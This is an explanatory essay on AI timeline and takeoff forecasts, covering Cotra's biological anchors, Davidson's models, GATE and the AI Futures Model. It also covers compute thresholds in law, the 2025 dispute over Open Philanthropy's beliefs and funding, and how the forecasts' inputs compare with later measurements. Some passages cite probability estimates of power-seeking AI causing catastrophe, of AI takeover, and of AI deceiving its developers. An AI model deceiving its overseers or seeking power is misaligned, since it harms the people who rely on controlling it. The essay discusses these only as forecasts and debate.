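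Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model whose results include economic growth of 2 to 20 times the recent rate of 3% while AI is automating the economy. In the model, even with cautious assumptions about research, the world could have enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. But under the default settings, the planner immediately devotes a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and advised readers not to treat the results as precise predictions.

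Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* discusses a simulation using the GATE model in which the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. This may mean that the world invests far too little in AI, but the result also follows from the beliefs given to the model's planner. GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, and workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so almost any investment that brings automation forward looks worthwhile. A real investor may doubt that assumption or expect competitors to take most of the profit. With an optional setting that makes the planner uncertain, Epoch AI still found that investment could exceed a fifth of output. The *Epoch impact report 2025* says that the model still needs calibrating against real-world data.

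### Forecasting from what AI can already do

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) kept effective compute and the research feedback loop, but left out the wider economy and no longer used biology to set the training requirement. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on it, had earlier helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The new model's first milestone was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

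The first version estimated the compute this would take from METR's time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that AI can complete. It related past horizons to effective compute and extended the trend to the point at which AI could complete long enough tasks. But nobody knows how long those tasks need to be, and Kokotajlo wondered whether they would take a person a month or 100 years.

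The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, the automated coder arrived around 2029 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, in 2034 if the doublings continued at a steady pace, and in 2030 if they continued at the faster pace seen since 2024.

The group's forecasts had also changed in less than a year. With Lifland's settings, the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before the milestone. The estimate fell partly because the old model had left out the tendency of software improvements to become harder to find, and partly because it had a programming error.

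The new model also made a software-driven takeoff less certain. Davidson had thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep accelerating after AGI, even without more hardware. The AI Futures Project asked more narrowly whether AI's improving judgement about which experiments to run would be enough to keep research accelerating. In Lifland's median case it was not, because each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings became shorter.

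### Simpler models and the coding speed-up

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the model was too complex and too sensitive to time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one setting, which controls whether horizon growth accelerates, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa cut the number of settings from 33 to eight, dropped time horizons, and assumed that AI would never automate research completely. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work and people do the rest, the gain in human labour per remaining task is:

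1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

Automating half the work doubles the effective amount of research labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Research speeds up by less, because extra labour has diminishing returns and experiments need compute. With a middling value for the returns to labour, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about two and a half times as fast. Much of the progress in Kwa's model therefore comes from the growing supply of chips.

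The median date for 99% automation was still 2032. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That is a strong conclusion from a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. Kwa also acknowledged that the model probably couldn't be tested on earlier years, since AI had done very little AI research before 2025.

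In a 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model, the team added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up their programmers. They preferred the second. In the simplest version of that method, the gain over ordinary human speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

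The evidence for these inputs was uneven. Anthropic's staff had estimated in surveys that their speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting the forecast from a speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date of the automated coder back by only about a year. As in Cotra's calculation, exponential growth makes the date depend less on the starting point and more on whether the growth continues.

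Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views. The revised forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing down.

### What training compute misses

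A model can often do better when it uses more compute on each answer, so training compute alone does not determine what it can do. Davidson noted this in 2023, citing an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought such methods could cut the size of the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000 or more. Including them made his central date about five years earlier.

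*GATE* converts the compute used to run a model into an equivalent amount of training compute. By default, running a model with 100 times as much compute on a task has the same effect as training it with ten times as much. This only works up to a limit, because a model that is too weak will fail however long it runs. Capability is still linked to compute, but forecasters now need to know how much compute developers and users have for running models as well as for training them.

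Data is a harder problem. Critics of Cotra's report had already raised it, and neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes data as a separate input. Davidson suggested that a fuller model could treat data and compute as partial substitutes. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland expected that modelling data properly would make his forecast slightly later, mainly if developers could not rely on AI-generated data.

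Reinforcement learning makes past trends in AI progress harder to extrapolate. Kokotajlo thought it might explain why AI had improved faster since 2024. Developers had been using little compute for it, so they could increase that amount very quickly while total training compute grew much more slowly. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the total, that source of growth will slow, and extrapolating the recent trend would then overestimate progress.

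A single number also leaves out differences between algorithms. One improvement might halve the compute needed to train a small model but cut the compute for a very large one by 90%. Another might use little compute to copy an existing model's abilities without producing any new ones. Some training steps must happen in order, so adding chips cannot speed them up. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

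Epoch AI responds that few other quantities predict long-run AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better algorithms. That is a reasonable defence for a forecast covering many years, but less so for comparing two models trained in different ways. In their 2026 revision, Kokotajlo and Lifland's team replaced effective compute as the default measure shown on the model's website with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They thought it was getting harder to treat training compute as one number that determines capability.

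### Compute thresholds in company policy and law

Companies and lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. It is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a safety policy that required new tests each time a model's effective compute rose fourfold. Governments instead set thresholds at fixed amounts of raw compute.

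| Rule | Training compute | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties in effect since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
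| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents | In effect since January 2026 |

European law presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". A developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. California requires developers above its threshold to publish a detailed safety framework only if their annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

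These rules share the reports' assumption that training compute indicates capability. That is not evidence that Cotra or Davidson influenced them, because scaling laws had already led many AI developers to think in terms of compute.

A fixed threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2026 could match one that took 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023, but would fall well below the European line. Cheaper chips, by contrast, let more developers cross the line.

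The European and Californian rules count compute that developers use to refine a model after its initial training, so they cover reinforcement learning. They do not count the compute used when customers run the finished model, so two systems on the same side of a threshold could differ greatly in what they can do. The European Commission can change its threshold as technology develops, and every year from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the state's definitions.

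## What the reports said together, and what they changed in funding and opinion

The six reports forecast different events, so their results can't simply be averaged.

| Report | Question | Method | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, June 2020 | Does past growth point to an explosive future? | Fits an accelerating growth equation to 12,000 years of output | Median explosion date of 2047 |
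| Carlsmith, September 2020 | How fast must a computer be to match the brain? | Counts spikes and synapses, with three rougher checks | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough |
| Cotra, September 2020 | When will someone be able to afford to train a transformative model? | Compares biological estimates of training compute with trends in price, spending and algorithms | 50% by 2052, 78% by 2100 |
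| Davidson, March 2021 | How likely is AGI, judging only by past effort and failure? | Adapts Laplace's rule of succession | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Will power-seeking AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2070? | Multiplies the probabilities of six premises | About 5%, raised in 2022 to over 10% |
| Davidson, June 2021 | Could AI make the economy grow by 30% a year before 2100? | Applies growth theory and personal judgement | About 30% |

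Cotra and Davidson roughly agree about the near term. Her framework gives transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, and his prior gives AGI 8%. Their estimates for 2100 differ widely, at 78% and 20%, mainly because Davidson deliberately ignored what AI could already do.

The growth forecasts are also hard to reconcile with Cotra's. She defined a transformative model as one that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so a 78% chance of affording one by 2100 suggests a high chance of explosive growth. Davidson's estimate was only about 30%, because he started from something closer to Cotra's cautious forecast and allowed for obstacles between building such an AI and seeing the growth. Quoting both headline figures therefore mixes two opinions about how soon capable AI will arrive.

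Several of the reports also depend on one another. Cotra based her main anchors on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Davidson took most of his 45% chance of a virtual worker from Cotra's framework, and Carlsmith drew on the timelines work for his 65% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070. An error in Cotra's forecast would therefore carry over into both of these estimates. Davidson's prior implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2070, and if Carlsmith had used it instead, his 5% risk estimate would have fallen to about 1.2%.

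### Karnofsky's "The Most Important Century"

Karnofsky brought most of this work together in a 2021 series of blog posts called "The Most Important Century". He argued that this could be the most important century in human history, because AI might automate everything people do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (September 2021), set out the forecasts side by side and gave his own:

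| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's anchors | Over 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | Over 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

An equal average of the rows would give a little under 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100. His figures are closer to the survey and to Cotra because he used Davidson's prior to decide how much evidence such a surprising claim needs, rather than as a forecast to average in. He thought the prior showed that AI research was young and investment in it was growing fast, so an early arrival should not be too surprising. He used the two growth reports in the same way, to answer the objection that explosive growth is too far from normal to take seriously. Another Open Philanthropy study, on past AI forecasts,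 suggested that people often exaggerate how much hype there was in the field's early decades.

The table did not include Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate, so readers who paired even odds of transformative AI by 2060 with a small chance of catastrophe were combining the series with his separate report.

Karnofsky acknowledged that no field of experts existed to confirm his conclusions. He compared the work to forecasting an election, which differs from studying political science. He did not want to leave it to AI researchers alone, which he thought would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He understood why a sceptic might find the discussion small, insular and flattering to the people in it, but he disagreed that everyone should wait for the field to mature, because transformative AI might arrive first, much as Covid-19 spread while institutions were still working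 out how to respond.

Karnofsky also described the reports as an attempt to prove the hypothesis wrong. He and his colleagues first asked experts, but their own arguments were too vague for anyone to refute. They then wrote the arguments down in detail and commissioned reviews, and he came to believe the hypothesis more strongly. This process gives the hypothesis only moderate support, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and some of them disagreed substantially. An outside exercise, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, found that his probabilities were reasonable in light of the reports he cited and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of those reports, but it could not show that the reports' shared assumptions were right.

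After five years of work, Karnofsky still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at "more than 10%", the same figure that had led him to make AI a high priority in 2016. The reports gave Open Philanthropy a better-documented reason for a decision it had already made, which weakens any claim that they redirected its money.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025, in a post titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked people who knew Open Philanthropy's history to check his account of it. He also criticised effective altruism, especially its Oxford branch. The movement, which aims to do as much good as possible, had shaped Open Philanthropy. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the movement had both held a median estimate of more than 30 years until AGI and had put the chance of ruin below 10%. He wrote that these beliefs "were in control of funding" and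 that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

His main examples were Cotra's forecast and Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to be based on something similar. He remembered that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did. Karnofsky's published median of 2060, ten years after hers, is consistent with that.

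Yudkowsky said that changing his mind would take evidence from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He did not consider it enough that staff had discussed other views or invited dissenters to speak.

### The replies from people who had worked with Open Philanthropy

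One reply, evidently by Rohin Shah, accepted part of the description. He wrote in the same thread that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin. He said that he knew this partly from private contact and that the summary left out much detail. But he doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders tend to concentrate on the scenarios they can most easily influence.

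Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that AI comes by 2036, but expects a grant to do 20 times as much good if it does, because few other people will have prepared. The early scenario then contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of expected benefit, while the later scenarios together contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The funder should therefore plan mostly for early AI, even though it thinks early AI is unlikely.

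Another reply, evidently by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that this was how Open Philanthropy had operated. He thought most of its AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures, and that its grants would have been very different if it had assumed AI would arrive late and be fairly safe. He added that many staff had expected AI within 30 years and put the risk above 10%. He had considered Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time, and believed that most of the people working on AI risk grants were more worried than Carlsmith was.

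Shlegeris's best evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 post, which gave the 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years as a reason for making the cause such a high priority. Shlegeris admitted that he had offered no comparable evidence about the risk estimates. His figure for the share of funding was an impression, and he was unsure how to make it precise.

Karnofsky also appears to have answered, in a longer copy of the thread. He oversaw the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, and spent significant time in those years asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. A probability of 10 to 50% by 2036 had seemed ample reason for urgent action, so refining it was less useful than finding grants that would do well in many scenarios. He compared this to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk, but doesn't need a full forecast of its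 price.

He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants. He remembered many of them wanting more money for alignment research, less effort on policy, and faster spending overall. He did not regret resisting their advice, although he now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. His account is first-hand, but he was also defending decisions he had made as a manager.

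The part of the charge about Oxford held up less well. The philosopher Toby Ord reported that in 2017 eight staff members of the Future of Humanity Institute, including himself, had each drawn a probability curve for when AGI would arrive. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so five of the eight gave AGI at least even odds of arriving within 17 years. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, said his own timelines had been wrong but that he did not speak for the others. He also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

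Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as the passengers are starting to listen to someone shouting about lifeboats. He also argued that a funder that says AI is probably far off and probably survivable, but offers money for papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good.

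That is a different complaint from the one he had asked people to contradict. Evidence that grants targeted scenarios where AI arrives early and is dangerous is direct evidence about whether milder beliefs determined where the money went. It can't show whether the research was good, or whether researchers toned down their opinions to please the funder.

Open Philanthropy had tried to keep grantees from tailoring their work to its beliefs. Shah recalled that while he worked at the Berkeley centre it funded, someone at Open Philanthropy declined to give him an opinion for this reason, which he found frustrating. His account conflicts somewhat with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling him which views would decide MIRI's funding, though different staff may have behaved differently. The precaution also became less effective once anyone could read Cotra's and Carlsmith's numbers.

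### What the grants show

MIRI is a useful test because its staff openly expected catastrophe. Open Philanthropy gave it roughly $14.6 million in four grants: $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million over three years in 2017, about $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant its largest to date. That grant and the second half of the 2019 grant together covered about 60% of the budget MIRI predicted for 2020 and 2021. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had joined Open Philanthropy as a funding partner.

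These sums are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy shut out people who were more pessimistic than its reports. But a funder can support an organisation without endorsing its forecasts, and Open Philanthropy made the first grant with what it called "strong reservations".

Open Philanthropy explained those reservations in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). It had arranged reviews of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best, all from a research agenda called Agent Foundations, which studies the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought other research was more likely to reduce the danger, and they agreed that MIRI's work would probably not help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was therefore judging MIRI partly by how useful its work would be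 if transformative AI came early, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's account would predict.

Reputation also affected funding. One participant in the 2025 thread had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared losing credibility by association. This was a rumour, but Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) confirms that it kept the 2016 grant small partly because of concern about the signal a large grant would send. An organisation can disadvantage an unpopular view in this way even if no report recommends doing so.

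Open Philanthropy set the amounts of the 2019 and 2020 grants by combining the judgements of a committee. All four grants came before Cotra and Carlsmith published the reports that Yudkowsky named. The grants are good evidence of the organisation's attitude in those years, but they can't show whether the finished reports later hurt MIRI's chances of funding.

The reports' interests show up clearly in grants for more forecasting. Open Philanthropy recommended about $13.3 million over four years for Neil Thompson's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which studies trends in AI and computing. It gave Epoch AI about $9 million in 2022 and 2023, and in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose work extends beyond AI. The first two recipients measure the quantities that Cotra's model depends on. But Open Philanthropy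 had already supported Thompson in November 2020, so the grants and the reports may both reflect an existing belief that compute was important.

Answering a reader's question about her report, Cotra agreed that the difference between timelines of 2032 and 2050 was a big deal and said it would affect how Open Philanthropy set its priorities. Her colleagues were running projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines. Shah's claim is therefore too strong if it is extended from technical research to the whole budget.

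### Karnofsky's 2022 statement on takeover

In August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who thought the odds of AI takeover were "under 10% or over 90%". A commenter quoted this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In his 2025 reply, Karnofsky agreed that this had been his view for most of the period in dispute.

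A range that starts at 10% is clearly different from a belief that ruin is less than 10% likely. It also excludes Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, which rises only to 8% if the dangerous systems are assumed to be feasible. Carlsmith had moved above 10% in May 2022, so by the middle of that year neither man publicly held the below-10% estimate that Yudkowsky said was in control.

Yudkowsky still did not find the statement helpful. It rejected near-certainty of doom, which was close to his own position, as firmly as it rejected complacency. It also came late in the period, and readers in 2021 had seen only the 5%. He has the better case on what Open Philanthropy publicised. Its most prominent numbers before 2022 were a median around 2050 and a risk of 5%, and nobody in the thread cited an equally prominent publication of its own from those years that argued for something more alarming.

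One reason may be that people kept such views private. A participant described a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They did not want to say so openly because they feared convincing others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Davidson's takeoff report, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, appeared two months after ChatGPT. One commenter said a cynic might think Open Philanthropy had held it back until then, but did not believe this. An engineer who had worked on the report confirmed that Davidson had built the basic model by December 2021 and spent the following year on revisions and checks.

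### Deference and the spread of the framework

Shah agreed that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy. He attributed this more to its reputation for careful thinking than to its money, and said that Yudkowsky's admirers deferred to him for the same reason. He thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

When the same organisation supplies both money and reputation, their effects are difficult to separate. Karnofsky had hoped that "The Most Important Century" would make its hypothesis more widely accepted, partly so that better critics would notice it. Wider acceptance can attract criticism, but it can also lead people to repeat a number because others use it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, thought the authors' working for a large funder was somewhat confounding, but that this mattered less than having someone argue about the subject in such detail.

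Some people also used the framework to reach conclusions very different from Cotra's. Kokotajlo, whose own inputs gave a median near 2030, once called her report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, and thought everyone's forecast should be a variation on her model. Yudkowsky objected that a method able to produce both 2030 and 2050 must be reflecting intuitions people already had. Kokotajlo said that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he admitted they still played a central role.

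Whether the reports made opinion too complacent depends on what people would otherwise have believed. 2050 seemed reassuringly distant to people in MIRI's circle but early to people elsewhere. Cotra had expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, whereas superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. A participant cited this gap against Yudkowsky's suspicion that forecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear, arguing that flattery should have brought their numbers closer to its own. Yudkowsky answered that the organisation might secretly have wanted criticism from the cautious side, but accepted that the forecasters might simply have been wrong.

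### The AI Worldviews Contest

He saw the same preference in a contest that Open Philanthropy launched in March 2023. It invited essays that might change Open Philanthropy's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. According to a participant in the 2025 thread, Open Philanthropy would not have run the contest if the FTX Future Fund had not started one before collapsing.

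The contest drew 135 entries and awarded a total of $225,000 to six of them (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its developers' control. David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 each. Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that AI would deceive its developers by default, and Freitas-Groff used comparable past events to estimate the risk of AI takeover. The $25,000 prizes went to Michael Cohen, for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates, for an essay on how uncertainty about the inputs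 affects forecasts of AI risk.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for its tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI. The tournament's superforecasters were much less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff.

Yudkowsky's description of the results is therefore broadly right, since the prizes favoured essays arguing that AI would arrive later or pose less risk. When a reader asked about this pattern, Schukraft acknowledged it and said it was not surprising that the winners were more sceptical of the danger, because the judges had wanted the strongest challenges to their views. But an essay arguing that AI was closer or deadlier than Open Philanthropy believed would also have challenged those views, and his answer doesn't explain why none won. The judges may have preferred one kind of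 criticism, or the more alarming entries may have been weaker.

All the judges worked for Open Philanthropy. Schukraft worried about groupthink and considered inviting outsiders, but decided that outsiders could not easily say which essays ought to change the organisation's mind. The winning essays changed it only slightly. He told a reader that the judges' views had not moved "a ton", and that other staff might well have picked different winners.

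## How the forecasts have fared by December 2026

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can say how far off Cotra's date of 2050 was. Her figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress are easier to check, because Epoch AI has since measured all three. In 2025, John Crox used those measurements in a report card on Davidson's takeoff model. Alexander then drew on the report card in Astral Codex Ten to work out what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast.

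### Inputs against outcomes

Cotra's forecast of training spending was close. In 2020, when the most expensive published training run had cost about $1 million, she expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025.

She was also roughly right about how fast computation would get cheaper. She forecast that its price would halve every 2.5 years, which means about 32% more FLOP per dollar each year, and Epoch AI's figures put the real improvement at 35 to 60%. But her starting point was too low, and in 2022 she concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. She had used the rental price of an older chip, but large companies paid less, newer chips were faster, and developers were learning to use more of their capacity.

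Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs. Training a model on the same chips for four months instead of two doubles the training compute, and developers did lengthen their runs.

The serious error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI found that efficiency tripled each year. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over six years the difference compounds:

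expected growth: 3.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2,200-fold

measured growth: 10.7<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1,500,000-fold

The second figure is about 700 times the first. The error in forecasting algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of about 150, and smaller errors in the same direction account for the rest. At the forecast rate, AI developers would have needed eleven years to reach the level of effective compute that they reached in six.

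The size of the gap depends on the forecast. Crox put the growth rate in Davidson's interactive model at about 2.5-fold a year, compared with a measured rate of 12-fold, which would compound to a gap of about 12,000-fold. The gap for Cotra was smaller at first because she expected spending to jump before 2025 and slow down afterwards. Her trends imply about 2×10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP for the largest run of 2025, counting from 2020. GPT-4.5 used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and five years of threefold gains in efficiency make that equivalent to more than 2×10<sup>28</sup>. Her forecast for 2025 was about ten times too low, but most of the error in her date came from the slower growth she expected later.

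### Why the image-recognition data misled

Cotra's main source on algorithms, Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, implied that efficiency grew by about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because it might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but the main problem was that even the unadjusted figure was far too low. Over six years, training becomes about five times as efficient with gains of 30% a year, 22 times with gains of 68%, and about 730 times with a yearly tripling.

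Later research found that the apparent pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Matching an image classifier from 2012 had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the large savings in compute. There was much more room to improve at the frontier, where models are bigger and tasks harder. The paper Cotra used contained a hint of this, since Hernandez and Brown had found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems. But she knew of only one other systematic study, which mostly predated deep learning, and she had warned that many readers would want to change this input.

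### What date the corrected model gives

Alexander wrote that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current opinion. Crox's calculation doesn't quite support this, because he made two changes:

| Settings in Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
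| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

For the second change, Crox judged that the best AI systems of late 2024, which had used about 10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of AI research work. He combined this with Davidson's estimate of how much more compute full automation would take, and lowered the requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2×10<sup>32</sup>. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to justify with data and thought anything from 1 to 10% was possible. After allowing for investors to run short of money, he gave an average date of 2030, with a cautious case of 2035 and an aggressive case of 2026.

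About half of the correction therefore came from replacing a requirement based on biology with a judgement about existing AI. The measured growth rates alone moved the date by five or six years.

In Cotra's model, faster algorithmic progress alone would leave the date for the medium-horizon anchor at about 2044, because she capped the total improvement. Without that cap, the measured rate brings the date much closer. The anchor required 3×10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, about 300 billion times the largest training runs of 2020. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes that gap in about 21 years, while growth of 10.7-fold closes it in 11, which gives a date of 2031.

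### The superforecasters' version of the model

Cotra's inputs look better when compared with those of other forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and of developments that might lead to them. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar used the answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who addressed each relevant question as inputs to Cotra's model.

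| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Epoch AI's measurements to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years, from 2025 | 8.4 years, from 2024 | About 9 months |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |

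With the superforecasters' median answers, the model gives a 20% chance that training a transformative model will be affordable by 2050, and a median date of around 2090. Their most aggressive answers move the median only to about 2065. The largest difference from Cotra's version comes from the estimates of spending. She asked how much a company would pay for something as valuable as transformative AI and worked backwards, whereas many superforecasters added a modest amount to the current cost.

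By the time Hadshar published the comparison in July 2023, the largest training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. A dollar also bought more computation than either they or Cotra had forecast, and the actual figure was outside the superforecasters' 90% range. The superforecasters were further off than Cotra, even though they made their forecasts two years after she made hers and for an earlier date.

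The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, but their question was easier. It covered only progress in image recognition, and Cotra had deliberately assumed that a general system would improve more slowly than that. The hardware questions also differed, because the superforecasters were predicting the retail price of a chip and Cotra had allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

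The superforecasters' own opinions were even more sceptical. They gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which they defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, although their inputs imply about 35% in Cotra's model. They evidently didn't consider their answers very carefully, because they also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, and the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070.

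### How Cotra revised her forecast

In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her most important reason was that she had required too capable a model, one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon learn to do the rest. If AI made the field progress ten times as fast, ten years of remaining work would take one.

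This also suggested that training would take less computation. A model that writes code and runs experiments gets feedback quickly and has a lot of code to learn from, so it might not need the long horizons that Cotra had thought necessary for learning new skills efficiently. She gave more weight to the chance that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would suffice. She also corrected her estimate of the price of computation, expected investment to rise as AI became more useful, and noted that deep learning had kept improving when it might have stalled.

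Some evidence pointed the other way. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the amount of data a model needs grows in proportion to its size, whereas Cotra had assumed it grows more slowly. She was also surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models.

Cotra did not directly raise her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input that proved least accurate. A reader asked whether she still thought efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year. Other readers noticed that her new probabilities rose quickly until 2026, barely rose from 2026 to 2030, and then rose quickly again, a pattern that is difficult to justify. She had called the numbers volatile and said the changes came mostly from further thought and discussion, and less from events.

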